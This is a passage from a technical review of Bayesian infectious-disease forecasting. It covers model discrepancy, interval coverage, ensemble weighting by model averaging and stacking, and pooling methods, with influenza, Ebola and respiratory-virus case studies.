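Random noise cannot represent an error that recurs at the same time every year. *Dynamic Bayesian Influenza Forecasting in the United States with Hierarchical Discrepancy* (Osthus, Gattiker and colleagues, 2019) fitted SIR curves to 16 seasons of national data on the share of medical visits for influenza-like illness. This share fell just after Christmas in every season, and in some it later rose to a second peak, which an SIR curve cannot reproduce because it has only one.

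Their model adds two discrepancy terms to the SIR curve. For season j and week t,

yⱼₜ ~ Beta(λπⱼₜ, λ(1 − πⱼₜ))

logit(πⱼₜ) = logit(Iⱼₜ) + μₜ + δⱼₜ

where π is the true share of people with influenza-like illness and logit(p) means log(p/(1 − p)). At low levels of illness, adding 0.1 on this scale raises the share by about 10%. The term μₜ is the error common to all seasons, such as the pattern around Christmas, and δⱼₜ is the error specific to one season.

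Both terms run backwards from the season's last week, T:

μₜ ~ Normal(μₜ₊₁, σμ²), with μ_T ~ Normal(0, σ_T²)

δⱼₜ ~ Normal(αⱼδⱼₜ₊₁, σⱼ²), with δⱼ_T = −logit(Iⱼ_T)

Illness in late May is much more predictable than illness in February, so the model sets its uncertainty for the end of the season first and works backward. The condition on δⱼ_T cancels the SIR curve in the last week, so the final level depends on μ_T and therefore on past seasons.

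The coefficient αⱼ, which the prior puts near 0.9, pulls the season-specific error towards zero, so its range does not keep widening as it would with a random walk. Far from the last week, and before any data from the season, a weekly σⱼ of 0.1 gives a 95% range of about 0.64 to 1.57 times the level without this error. With σⱼ = 0.2, the range is 0.41 to 2.46. Osthus and colleagues estimate σⱼ for each season, drawing partly on the other seasons.

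The model fixes the observation noise parameter λ at 4,500, which gives a standard deviation of 0.25 percentage points when 3% of visits are for influenza-like illness. It uses only national data, so it shares discrepancy across seasons but not across regions.

### Coverage in sixteen influenza seasons

To test the model, Osthus and colleagues left out one season at a time, fitted the model to all the others and to the first weeks of that season, and forecast its remaining weeks. They repeated this from week 3 to week 30, adding one week of data at a time. Their 95% intervals contained 89.4% of outcomes across 8,064 forecasts.

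| Group of forecasts | Coverage of 95% intervals |
| --- | --- |
| One week ahead | 96.4% |
| One to four weeks ahead | 91.9% |
| Seven weeks ahead | 84.3% |
| Forecasts for week 20, in mid-February | 73.2% |
| Forecasts made just after the Christmas fall | 80.8% |
| Worst season, 1999–2000 | 55.6% |
| Best seasons, 2005–06, 2006–07 and 2011–12 | 100% |

Forecasting just after Christmas was difficult because the drop in illness could mean either that the season had peaked or that illness would soon rise again.

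Three unusual seasons account for almost 60% of the misses but only 18% of the forecasts. Coverage would be 94.6% without them, but a forecaster could not have left them out, because nobody knows in advance which seasons will be unusual. A test on 2015–16 alone would have given 95.2% coverage and no sign of overconfidence. Sixteen seasons are enough to show that the model was sometimes badly overconfident, but the overall coverage of 89.4% is an imprecise estimate because misses cluster within seasons.

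In a discussion published with the paper, Minin, Fintzi and colleagues objected that some early-season intervals covered nearly every plausible level of illness, which suggested that the model was too flexible. Osthus and colleagues replied that early data cannot distinguish a mild season from a severe one. The coverage figures support this reply, because average coverage did not exceed 96.2% for forecasts made in any week. The wide early intervals were therefore not too wide on average.

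### Comparison with competing forecasts

Osthus and colleagues compared the model with 14 entries to the CDC's 2015–16 influenza challenge and 30 entries to the 2016–17 challenge. The targets were illness one to four weeks ahead, the start of the season, and the timing and height of the peak. The model had the best average logarithmic score in both seasons. It ranked first in both seasons for forecasts three and four weeks ahead, and no lower than sixth on any target.

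The comparison used only the data available each week, including figures that officials later revised. The developers had no 2016–17 data when they built the model, so that season is the stronger test.

The challenge's score also gave credit for probability placed on values close to the outcome. In *Multiscale influenza forecasting*, Osthus and Moran (2021) point out that this makes the score improper. They find that their newer model, Dante, outperformed the 2019 model on both this score and a proper one.

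Dante describes illness in each state without an SIR curve, as a combination of a pattern common to all states and seasons, a state effect, a season effect and an interaction between the two effects. Unlike the 2019 model, it shares information across places as well as seasons. It combines the state forecasts, weighted by population, into regional and national forecasts. Dante was more accurate than the 2019 model at all three levels, and its 90% intervals were narrower.

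Dante's 90% intervals contained close to 90% of outcomes for states, but fewer for regions and for the whole country. Coverage also fell at longer horizons and was generally better after the peak than before it. National coverage may have been lower because the model underestimated the correlation between forecast errors in different states. For example, suppose 50 equally weighted states have correct individual intervals, but the model assumes a correlation of 0.2 between their errors when it is actually 0.4. The 90% interval for the national average would then contain only about 77% of outcomes.

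Dante differs from the older model in several ways, so its success does not show which part of the older model was at fault. *Forecasting Influenza Hospitalizations Using a Bayesian Hierarchical Nonlinear Model with Discrepancy* (Wadsworth and Niemi, 2024) isolates the effect of a discrepancy term by fitting otherwise identical models with and without it. The models forecast hospital admissions in 53 US locations during the 2023–24 season, using either an SIR curve or a more flexible curve that can rise and fall at different speeds.

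Allowing for discrepancy improved the average weighted interval score, calculated on a logarithmic scale, in 11 of 12 pairs of models and left it unchanged in the other. The improvement was 3% to 10% with the SIR curve but at most about 2% with the flexible curve, which probably had less systematic error left to correct. In a separate simulation based on earlier seasons, discrepancy most clearly improved forecasts made shortly before Christmas. These scores do not show whether the intervals had their nominal coverage. Wadsworth and Niemi also caution against assuming that the same models will do best in other seasons.

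### When data cannot separate discrepancy from transmission

In the 2019 model, adding 0.2 to every μₜ and subtracting 0.2 from every δⱼₜ leaves the predicted illness unchanged. Both sets of values fit the data equally well, so the model needs constraints and priors to separate them. The same problem arises between discrepancy and transmission, where it affects the forecast more.

Suppose the logarithm of reported illness has been growing by 0.2 a week more than expected. The excess could come from faster transmission, which will continue, or from a temporary discrepancy that is about to stop growing. If both have a prior standard deviation of 0.1, the posterior attributes half the excess to each. After four more weeks, the transmission part raises expected illness by a factor of about 1.5. If the prior standard deviation of the discrepancy is 0.05 instead, the posterior attributes 80% of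 the excess to transmission, and the factor is 1.9.

More precise data would improve the estimate of the total excess, but would not settle how much of it comes from transmission. Even with perfect measurements, the standard deviation of the transmission part would remain 0.07 under the first prior and 0.045 under the second, so the narrower discrepancy prior also makes the forecaster more confident about transmission.

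Models without a discrepancy term have a similar problem, as the SIR curves with different transmission and recovery rates showed. *Interpretability of Epidemiological Models* (2021), which examines a model used for forecasting in a large Indian city, notes that the problem gets worse as models become more complex.

Osthus and colleagues fixed the initially susceptible share at 90% in their 2019 model because a single season's data cannot determine it. Minin and colleagues used data from several epidemics to estimate the share initially protected from infection, assuming it was the same in every season. Their estimate was much lower than the 10% implied by the 2019 model. It depends on that assumption, but it suggests that 90% was a poor choice for interpreting transmission.

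Osthus and colleagues respond that they do not need to separate the components because their aim is forecasting. This is reasonable while conditions stay similar, because the forecast depends on the components' sum. Predicting the effect of closing schools, however, requires separating them, because closures would change transmission but not necessarily the discrepancy. Osthus and colleagues also suggest that estimating the susceptible share for each season might widen the intervals and improve their coverage.

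### A new pathogen has no past seasons

The shared discrepancy is useful because influenza seasons resemble one another. Osthus and colleagues excluded the seasons starting in 2008 and 2009 because of the H1N1 pandemic, and say their model would be inappropriate for pandemic influenza. Its prior assumes that the next season resembles previous ones, including a return to low levels by late May.

Some of the discrepancy could still apply to a new respiratory disease. As Lance Waller notes in another published discussion of the 2019 model, the holidays change how people mix, whether they seek care and how promptly clinics report. The effects on care-seeking and reporting might recur if the same clinics collected the data. But μₜ combines these effects with changes in influenza transmission, and national illness data alone are not enough to separate them.

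Even the Christmas pattern does not appear every season. In Wadsworth and Niemi's data, which cover 2010–11 to 2023–24, illness had no peak in Christmas week in 2020–21, during the COVID-19 pandemic, or in 2022–23, when influenza peaked early. A forecaster facing a new pathogen could use past discrepancies as a rough guide to the typical size of a model's errors, but they would be a much less reliable guide to the errors' timing and direction. The errors could also be larger than any seen in ordinary influenza seasons, since people rarely change their behaviour as much for seasonal influenza as they did for COVID-19.

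Another option is to learn about the model's errors during the new epidemic, but there are few errors to learn from in the first weeks. A 2026 cholera study also builds forecast intervals from model discrepancy.

### What retrospective tests can hide

Testing a model on revised data can hide mistakes it would have made with the data available at the time. For example, the data available after week 13 of the 2015–16 season implied that the influenza season had begun in week 11, and the 2019 model gave this a probability of 1 because it treated published figures as final. A week later, officials revised the figure for week 11 to below the threshold. The official start turned out to be week 16, so the forecast received the worst possible score.

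Leaving out one season at a time also gives the model data from later seasons. The test forecasts for 1999–2000 used data up to 2015–16, whereas a forecaster at the time would have had very few earlier seasons for estimating the discrepancy. This probably makes the coverage figures for early seasons too favourable, although the figure for 1999–2000 was already poor.

Researchers can also make modelling choices after seeing the outcomes. Osthus and colleagues chose λ partly because it gave good predictions, and set some priors by trial and error until simulated seasons looked plausible. Picking the best of many models can also overstate how well it predicts. If the scores of 24 equally good models differed only by independent random variation, the best would appear almost two standard deviations better than average. Wadsworth and Niemi's 24 models share data and components, so the effect is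 probably smaller, but part of the best model's lead may still be due to chance.

Live forecasting removes these advantages. The 2019 model came first in both retrospective comparisons, but in the 2017–18 challenge it came third for national forecasts and fourth among 29 models for national and regional forecasts combined. The competitors were different, so the lower ranking does not measure the effect of hindsight. Dante won both the national and regional challenge and the state challenge in 2018–19. These wins are stronger evidence of its accuracy than the retrospective comparison, but they do not show that its intervals were wide enough.

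## Retrospective tests of combining several models

A discrepancy term widens one model's forecast to allow for that model's errors. A forecaster can also run several models with different assumptions and combine their forecasts, which is the sum over models in the predictive integral. The width of the resulting intervals depends on how much weight each model gets and how the weighted distributions are merged. In a retrospective test on two influenza seasons, different ways of merging the same forecasts produced 95% intervals that contained between 78% and 96% of outcomes.

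### Bayesian model averaging

Bayesian model averaging gives each model a weight equal to its posterior probability:

P(m | D) = p(D | m) × P(m) / Σⱼ p(D | j) × P(j)

Here P(m) is the model's prior probability, often the same for every candidate. The marginal likelihood p(D | m) is the probability of the data under the model, averaged over the prior for its parameters. It equals the product of the probabilities that the model gave to each count, using only the counts before it:

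p(D | m) = p(y₁ | m) × p(y₂ | y₁, m) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, m) × …

Small weekly advantages therefore multiply. If model A gives each weekly count a probability 20% higher than model B does, the probability it gives to the whole series is about 6 times B's after ten weeks and about 9,000 times B's after fifty.

These weights are right if one of the candidate models generated the data and the priors are correct. In that case, the combined intervals would have their nominal coverage over many epidemics drawn from those priors.

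### Weights when every candidate is wrong

None of the candidate models exactly describes a real epidemic. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the consequences with a simple example. The data come from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and standard deviation 1. The eight candidate models have the same standard deviation, but their means are the whole numbers from 1 to 8. As data accumulate, Bayesian model averaging gives the model with mean 3 a weight approaching 1, because its mean is closest to 3.4. The forecast then relies on a single model and no longer includes any model uncertainty.

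The weights can become extreme before the data reliably identify the better model. After n observations, the log odds of mean 3 against mean 4 have an expected value of n/10 and a standard deviation of √n, so both are 10 when n is 100. At that point, one model has more than 95% of the weight in about 86% of datasets, and the worse model has more weight than the better one in about one in six datasets. If the true mean were 3.5, the two models would be equally wrong, but one of them would still, by chance, have more than 95% of the weight in about three-quarters of datasets.

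*The good, the bad, and the ugly* (2018) describes this polarisation for evolutionary trees, where Bayesian methods often give implausibly high probabilities. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) documents it in macroeconomics and neuroscience, including cases where other measures of fit show little difference between the models. A weight of 99% therefore means that a model has predicted the data much better than the other candidates, not that it is 99% likely to be true or even that it is good.

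The weights also depend on priors that barely affect the forecast. Yao and colleagues point out that if a parameter is probably between −1 and 1, widening its normal prior from a standard deviation of 10 to 100 hardly changes its posterior but divides the model's probability by about 10. The effect can be larger in epidemic models. Karami and colleagues used uniform priors from 0 to 25 for three rates. If the data rule out rates above 2.5, narrowing all three priors to end at 2.5 would leave the forecast unchanged but multiply the marginal likelihood by 1,000.

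Bayesian model averaging may not settle on the true model even when it is one of the candidates. In one simulation by Yao and colleagues, the largest of 15 regression models was true. Most methods gave it all the weight in large samples, but Bayesian model averaging did not, because of its parameter priors. *Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) likewise notes that the prior has to match the actual distribution of the parameter.

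Epidemic modellers produce many near-duplicate models, which can also reduce the weight on a better model. In the example with eight candidates, 15 observations typically give the model with mean 3 about 82% of the weight and the model with mean 4 about 18%. Adding four more copies of the worse model, each with the same prior probability, cuts the better model's share to 47%.

### Stacking

Stacking chooses the weights that would have made the combined forecast most accurate. In the version that Yao and colleagues recommend, the weights maximise

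(1/n) × Σᵢ log [ Σₘ wₘ × p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, m) ]

where y₋ᵢ means all the data except yᵢ, and the weights are positive and add up to 1. Leaving out each observation before predicting it prevents a flexible model from getting credit for memorising the data. In an epidemic, a forecaster should predict each count only from earlier ones, since later counts reveal a lot about the one left out.

In the example with a true mean of 3.4, stacking eventually gives about 60% of the weight to the model with mean 3 and 40% to the one with mean 4. The mixture has roughly the right mean but a standard deviation of 1.11 instead of 1, so it's a little too wide. Extra copies of a model make no difference in principle, because they add no new distributions to combine.

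*Bayesian hierarchical stacking* (2021) compares stacking and Bayesian model averaging to voting systems. In its example, one model predicts better for three-quarters of outcomes and the other for the remaining quarter. If the models differ enough, stacking gives them weights of about three-quarters and one-quarter, regardless of how much better the winning model predicts each outcome. The weights in Bayesian model averaging do depend on the size of those margins. Stacking weights can be extreme too, particularly when the models are similar.

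Stacking needs enough past forecasts to learn from. Yao and colleagues found it unstable in very small samples, and their fast approximation to cross-validation was poor with fewer than five observations per parameter. A four-parameter model would need 20 weekly counts to reach that threshold, and many outbreaks end sooner. *Uncertainty quantification for epidemiological forecasts of COVID-19 through combinations of model predictions* (2020) notes that stacking also needs each model's full predictive distribution or samples from it.

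Stacking has only a partial Bayesian justification. *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016) proves that stacking approaches the best Bayesian decision when the true model isn't among the candidates but someone could in principle write it down. The proof doesn't cover cases where nobody can specify the true model, as is usual in an epidemic.

### A hierarchical ensemble for foot-and-mouth disease

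In *A Bayesian Ensemble Approach for Epidemiological Projections*, Lindström, Tildesley and Webb (2015) adapted a method from climate research that treats each model's result as a noisy measurement of the same unknown quantity. They used it to project how long the UK's 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic would have lasted without the culling of livestock on farms bordering infected ones.

Nine versions of a single simulation model stood in for nine different models. The versions varied the infectiousness of farms and the scaling of distance between them, by up to 5% in one ensemble and up to 20% in another. Lindström and colleagues ran each version 200 times under each culling policy. For the policy that the authorities actually followed, the ensemble model is

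xᵢ ~ Normal(μ, 1/λᵢ)

x₀ ~ Normal(μ, 1/τ₀)

where xᵢ is the average logarithm of the outbreak's duration in version i, x₀ is the logarithm of the actual duration, and μ is the expected value that they want to estimate. The precision λᵢ acts as the version's weight, and is larger for versions that agree with the others and with the real outbreak. The precision τ₀ describes how much chance makes outbreaks vary. One outbreak can't reveal this, so the estimate comes mostly from the spread of the simulations. A similar equation covers the alternative policy and allows for versions that overestimate the duration under both.

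Each weight depends on only two simulated averages, one per policy, so its prior matters. With one supposedly vague prior, the posterior for the expected duration had separate peaks at the predictions of individual versions, while with another it was smooth. Lindström and colleagues solved this by estimating the mean and shape of the prior from all nine versions together. Changing the priors on that mean and shape a hundredfold then made almost no difference.

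This hierarchical structure treats the models as random draws from a population of reasonable models. If they are, the choice of models should have little effect. In the ensemble with 20% variation, the central version got about 1.7 times the weight of the version that predicted the shortest outbreak, although both weights were very uncertain. The analysis suggested that the outbreak would probably have been longer and larger without the extra culling, but all the simulations came from one underlying model.

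Lindström and colleagues then tested the method on simulated outbreaks with a known expected duration. When the true parameters were at the centre of both ensembles, the 95% intervals for expected duration contained the true value in all ten outbreaks. When infectiousness and the distance scaling were both 10% lower, the wider ensemble's intervals still contained the true value every time, but the narrower ensemble's missed it, even though its nearest version was only about 5% off in each parameter. These intervals are for the average duration of many outbreaks, so the test does not measure coverage for the duration of a single one.

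Treating models as independent draws also makes intervals narrower as models are added. Ignoring the real outbreak, if the versions' average log durations have a standard deviation of 0.1 around μ, nine versions determine the expected duration to within about 6.5%, and ninety to within 2%. If the extra versions are variants of the same model, most of that added precision is false.

### Weights that change as data arrive

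Temfack and Wyse (2025), in *A sequential ensemble approach to epidemic modeling*, combined two models with different structures. One is a Hawkes process, in which each case temporarily raises the expected number of later ones:

expected cases = (1 − past cases / N) × Rₜ × Σₛ yₛ × φₜ₋ₛ

Here N is the population, yₛ is the number of cases on day s, and the weights φ decline with time since infection. This is a renewal model that accounts for immunity, and the other is a stochastic SEIR model. Transmission follows a random walk in both models, and SMC² (the nested particle filter described earlier) fits each one separately as data arrive.

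Temfack and Wyse weight each model in proportion to the probability it gave the latest count, whereas full Bayesian model averaging would use its whole record. If the Hawkes process gave that count a probability of 0.02 and the SEIR model gave it 0.01, their weights are two-thirds and one-third, regardless of their earlier predictions. The weights are therefore not the models' probabilities given all the data. In preliminary simulations, this rule did slightly better than using the full record. It lets a model regain weight quickly after a run of poor predictions, but one lucky prediction can also change the weights, which then stay fixed for the whole forecast.

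The tests used weekly influenza cases in Ireland from May 2022 to June 2024 and daily COVID-19 cases from February to December 2020. The influenza analysis used an SEIRS model, in which immunity wanes. The table shows the coverage of 95% intervals and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), for which lower scores are better.

| Test | Hawkes process | SEIR or SEIRS | Model average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
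| Influenza, fitted period: coverage | 80% | 88% | 83% |
| Influenza, 14-week forecast: coverage | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Influenza, 14-week forecast: CRPS | 33.3 | 41.3 | 27.9 |
| COVID-19, fitted period: coverage | 65% | 84% | 80% |
| COVID-19, three-week forecast: coverage | 81% | 100% | 100% |
| COVID-19, three-week forecast: CRPS | 106.5 | 107.0 | 106.4 |

Averaging the models clearly improved the influenza forecast but made almost no difference for COVID-19. Each disease had only one forecast, so 100% coverage is weak evidence that the intervals are reliable, and the influenza forecast was made during a stable period of decline. The intervals for the fitted period are for expected cases and leave out reporting noise, which probably explains part of their low coverage.

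In three simulated epidemics, the 95% forecast intervals from averaging the two models contained every later count. The average had the best continuous ranked probability score of the three methods in one epidemic and the second-best in the other two, so averaging mainly avoided reliance on the worse model. One forecast began just before a surge in transmission that neither the models nor their average predicted. Both models assumed complete reporting and no imported cases, so changing their weights can't correct either assumption.

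### Averaging probabilities or quantiles

Once the models have weights, the forecaster has to merge their distributions. A linear pool averages the probabilities at each possible count x:

F(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ × Fᵢ(x)

where Fᵢ(x) is the probability that model i gives to a count of x or less. Bayesian model averaging and stacking both produce linear pools, with different weights. A quantile average instead averages the counts at each probability level θ:

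F⁻¹(θ) = Σᵢ wᵢ × Fᵢ⁻¹(θ)

Both have the same mean, but the variance of the linear pool includes the disagreement between models:

variance = Σᵢ wᵢσᵢ² + Σᵢ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ)²

Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, illustrate the difference between pooling forecasts and averaging their quantiles with two equally weighted normal forecasts. One has mean 100 and standard deviation 10, and the other has mean 120 and standard deviation 5. Both combinations have mean 110. The pool's variance is 162.5, the sum of the average variance within the models (62.5) and the variance between their means (100). Its standard deviation is therefore 12.7, and its distribution has two peaks. The quantile average is a normal distribution with standard deviation 7.5 and a single peak at 110, although neither original forecast peaks there.

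The 95% interval runs from 84 to 128 for the pool and from 95 to 125 for the quantile average. If one of the two models is right and each is equally likely to be, coverage is 95% for the pool and 75% for the quantile average. If outcomes instead follow a normal distribution with mean 110 and standard deviation 7.5, coverage is 99% for the pool and 95% for the quantile average.

### What disagreement represents

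Howerton and colleagues argue that the choice between a linear pool and a quantile average should depend on why the models disagree. If the models represent different possible futures, such as lasting or waning immunity, the combined forecast should keep the disagreement, which favours a linear pool. If they are noisy estimates of the same distribution, their differences are more like sampling error, which a quantile average can remove.

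One study combined four simulated models of an outbreak among 1,000 people, each with a different average transmission rate. In one experiment, two models assumed lasting immunity and two assumed that it waned after 26 weeks on average. With waning immunity, the infection either died out after 500 to 1,000 cases or persisted and caused 1,500 to 2,000 within a year. The linear pool kept both possibilities. The quantile average moved the upper peak to between 1,000 and 1,500, where few outcomes fell. The pool had the better CRPS for 84% of simulated outcomes.

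For the height of the first peak, however, the quantile average scored better for 54% of outcomes, and for 71% when the true transmission rate was the average of the four models' rates. Immunity had little time to wane before that peak, so the models disagreed mainly about transmission. The better method can therefore differ between two forecasts from the same models.

Separating the two kinds of disagreement is harder with real models, since their forecasts may differ in assumptions, data and technical errors at once. A linear pool of well-calibrated forecasts is too wide unless the forecasts are identical, but if the individual forecasts are too narrow, the extra width can compensate.

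### Four ensembles for two influenza seasons

Shandross, Howerton and colleagues (2026), in *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health*, compared these methods on FluSight forecasts from 2021–22 and 2022–23. The data covered 53 weeks of forecasts from 42 models by 25 teams, predicting up to four weeks ahead. The teams made their forecasts in real time, but the researchers combined them afterwards, giving every model equal weight.

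Teams had submitted each forecast as 23 quantiles, so the researchers had to reconstruct full distributions before pooling them. They tried normal and lognormal tails, which gave almost identical results. They also tested the quantile average described above and a quantile median, the method FluSight's own ensemble uses.

| Forecast | Weighted interval score | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 95% intervals |
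| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear pools | 34.4 | 57% | 96% |
| Quantile median | 37.7 | 48% | 81% |
| Quantile mean | 39.5 | 46% | 78% |
| Best-scoring single model | 31.9 | 40% | 85% |
| Baseline | 47.1 | 50% | 78% |

The pools had the best coverage at the 95% level because the individual models' intervals were too narrow and combining models that disagreed widened them. Among the ten models that forecast for at least 80% of the two seasons, 95% intervals contained between 45% and 92% of outcomes.

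But widening or narrowing every interval by the same percentage would not fix either the pools or the quantile median. If forecast errors were normal, coverage of 57% would mean that the pools' 50% intervals were about 18% too wide, while their 95% intervals were only about 5% too wide. The quantile median's 50% intervals were nearly right, but its 95% intervals would have needed to be about 50% wider.

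Most of the improvement over the baseline came from better intervals. The pools' weighted interval score was 27% lower than the baseline's, while no ensemble reduced the average error of the central forecast by more than 9%. The best single model scored better than every ensemble, but a forecaster would have had to know in advance which model that was.

The pools did especially well in 2022–23, when influenza peaked unusually early and high and many models were overconfident. In the milder season, the quantile methods were more reliable. Wide intervals helped in the unusual season, but two seasons are too few to show how often such seasons occur. Shandross and colleagues note that simple linear pools have tended to produce forecasts that are too wide in other short-term forecasting studies.

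### Why models can share a blind spot

The models submitted to a forecasting project are not a random sample of all possible models. Teams choose methods they know, read the same research and fit their models to the same surveillance data. Some submit several versions of one model. If all the models extend the recent trend, their forecasts can agree closely just before the trend changes.

Disagreement between models reveals only the errors that differ between them. As an invented example, suppose ten models each report a standard deviation of 10 cases. Each also has an unreported error of its own, with a standard deviation of 10, and all ten share another error. The coverage of the combined 95% intervals, using a normal approximation, depends on the size of the shared error:

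| Standard deviation of shared error | Linear pool | Quantile average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 99% | 94% |
| 10 | 94% | 82% |
| 20 | 77% | 61% |

The models disagree by the same amount in every row, so a forecaster can't tell from their forecasts which row applies. In the middle row, the pool has nearly the right coverage only because the disagreement happens to be about as large as the shared error. A similar coincidence may explain the pattern in the FluSight comparison, but overconfidence within each model could also produce it.

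Adding more models reduces the effect of their individual errors but leaves their shared error unchanged. For this reason, Lindström and colleagues warn against deliberately making models similar. Howerton and colleagues include an extreme case in which all four models assume lasting immunity. In a population of 1,000, none can predict more than 1,000 infections. If immunity wanes and the infection persists, the total can reach 1,500 to 2,000, and no choice of weights or averaging method would give that outcome any probability.

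## Real-time forecasts from single Bayesian models

Many outbreak forecasts come from one team using one model, so disagreement between models cannot widen the intervals. The forecaster has to build an allowance for the model's errors into the model itself, and has to decide how large to make it while counts are incomplete and without knowing whether people's behaviour is about to change.

Researchers use "real-time" in two senses. Some teams issued forecasts during an outbreak and scored them later. Others built a model that could run every week but tested it afterwards on the final data, which removes the problem of data revisions.

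### Ebola in Sierra Leone, 2014–15

From late November 2014, researchers at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine published weekly Ebola forecasts for Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts* (Funk, Camacho and colleagues, 2019) evaluated the forecasts for Western Area, one of the worst-affected parts of Sierra Leone. The evaluation starts with a forecast from 24 August 2014, three months before the researchers began publishing, so only part of it tests live forecasts.

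The team calls its model semi-mechanistic because an SEIR model describes how infections progress, but no mechanism explains why transmission changes. The logarithm of the transmission rate follows a random walk, which can absorb the effects of new isolation beds or growing public awareness. Each week, the team used particle MCMC to estimate the initial reproduction number (R), the initial number of infectious people, the typical size of the random walk's steps and the overdispersion of reported cases. It fixed the incubation and infectious periods at values from patient records.

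The published forecasts included parameter uncertainty, randomness in transmission and reporting noise. They held transmission at its latest estimated value, so they did not allow for later changes. The main patient database lagged behind events, so the team took the latest weeks' cases from daily situation reports, without modelling how those figures might be revised.

Funk and colleagues did not report coverage. They tested whether the positions of the outcomes in the forecasts (the PIT values) had the even spread that calibrated forecasts would produce. They treated a p-value above 0.1 as no evidence of miscalibration and one of 0.01 or less as good evidence of it. They compared 16 ways of simulating forward from the same fitted model, including these three:

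| Version of the forecast | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As published | 0.02 | 0.02 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
| Without chance in transmission or reporting noise | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.03 | <0.01 |
| Without either, but with transmission still drifting | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.02 | <0.01 |

The best versions showed no clear miscalibration one or two weeks ahead, but every version was miscalibrated at four weeks. The published version did poorly at every horizon. With only 24 forecasts at one week and 21 at four, all from one outbreak, a high p-value is weak evidence of good calibration. The researchers identified the best version afterwards, although they found its advantage was visible from early in the epidemic.

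### Why removing noise helped

Transmission involves chance and reporting is noisy, so leaving out both should have made the intervals too narrow. Calibration improved instead, which suggests that the intervals were already too wide. The other scores support this. One week ahead, the best version's forecasts had an average spread equivalent to a standard deviation of 91 cases. If the forecasts had been calibrated and roughly normal, their medians would have missed by about 73 cases on average, but they missed by 42. Three weeks ahead, the spread was 230 cases and the average error was 93, compared with an expected error of about 184.

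Much of the width probably came from uncertainty about current transmission. Even in the final fit, which used the whole epidemic, the 90% interval for R in early November ran from 0.4 to 3.7. Over two generations, an R of 0.4 cuts new infections by 84%, while an R of 3.7 multiplies them by almost 14. Parameter uncertainty that large could produce wide forecast intervals with little contribution from the other sources.

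The forecasts were also too high. Outcomes fell on average near the 43rd percentile of the best version's forecasts one week ahead, and near the 30th four weeks ahead. The median estimate of R fell from 2.9 in August to 0.3 in February, while each forecast assumed that transmission would stay constant or drift without a trend. Modelling the logarithm of the transmission rate also allowed very high values.

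A related model had the same two faults on simulated data. *Real-time forecasting of infectious disease dynamics with a stochastic semi-mechanistic model* (Funk, Camacho and colleagues, 2016) describes the team's entry in a forecasting challenge based on the Liberian epidemic. This version of the model left out randomness in individual infections and held transmission constant after the forecast date. Its 50% intervals contained 50% to 60% of outcomes at short horizons. Ten weeks ahead, the intervals were too wide, containing more than 70% of outcomes, and the forecasts tended to be too high, with fewer than 40% of outcomes above the median.

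In Western Area, a simple time-series model made more accurate three-week forecasts than the best semi-mechanistic version, with a ranked probability score of 53 against 81 (lower is better), even though its calibration p-value was slightly lower, indicating worse calibration.

### New Zealand, winter 2025

New Zealand's first winter forecasting programme covered SARS-CoV-2, influenza and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). Plank, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand*, set out a model that follows each virus from transmission to report:

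1. The logarithm of R follows a Gaussian process with mean 0, standard deviation 0.1 and a correlation time of 30 days.
2. New infections follow the Poisson renewal model introduced earlier.
3. Two delay distributions spread the infections over later dates of report and hospital admission. For SARS-CoV-2, the ratio of admissions to cases follows a random walk.
4. The reported counts follow negative binomial distributions around the expected numbers, after an adjustment for the day of the week.

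A particle filter with 100,000 particles fits the model one day at a time. For SARS-CoV-2, it weights each particle by how well it predicts both cases and admissions. For the other two viruses, it uses only admissions to four Auckland hospitals. During the 28-day forecast, R continues to vary but tends to return towards 1.

Plank and colleagues compared forecasts from 20 weekly starting dates with the data available at the end of the season:

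| Daily count | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 95% intervals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SARS-CoV-2 cases | 60.9% | 99.5% |
| SARS-CoV-2 admissions | 61.1% | 97.7% |
| Influenza admissions | 62.7% | 99.6% |
| RSV admissions | 68.5% | 98.2% |

These figures pool all 28 days, so they could hide differences between short and long horizons. The 99.5% for cases means that about three of some 560 daily counts fell outside the interval, but the forecasts overlap and come from a single season. The scored forecasts start between 4 May and 14 September, whereas the weekly reports contained no forecasts until 1 August. More than half of the scored forecasts therefore date from when the team was still developing and testing the model.

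### Variances set by hand

If forecast errors were normally distributed, 99.5% coverage by the 95% intervals for cases would mean that those intervals were about 43% too wide. The 50% intervals would be about 27% too wide. Plank and colleagues also conclude that the model overestimated uncertainty.

Some of the excess coverage arises because counts are whole numbers, especially for RSV, where many days had no admissions. Even a forecaster who knew that a daily count was Poisson with mean 2 would give a 50% interval of 1 to 3, which contains 72% of outcomes, and a 95% interval of 0 to 5, which contains 98%. Those figures are close to the RSV results. At the SARS-CoV-2 peak of around 28 cases a day, rounding adds only about 4 percentage points to the coverage of a 50% interval and less than 1 to that of a 95% interval.

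The choice of variances could explain the rest. The team adjusted the standard deviation and correlation time of log R, and the dispersion of the reports, until the fit looked good. They chose not to estimate these quantities because of the extra complexity and computing time. With the dispersion parameter set to 25, an expected count of 28 has a variance of 28 + 28²/25 = 59 and a standard deviation of 7.7, compared with 5.3 under Poisson noise. If reporting noise was Poisson, this setting alone made next-day intervals about 46% too wide.

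The system included chance in transmission, reporting noise and uncertainty about current and future R, but it treated the generation interval, the delays and the variances as known. It also ignored data revisions, although officials regularly raised the latest week's SARS-CoV-2 case counts a week later and revised some days' admissions several times. Too much variance in one part of the model can compensate for uncertainty missing from another, so high coverage does not show that the model included every source of uncertainty correctly.

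### COVID-19 in Wisconsin, 2020

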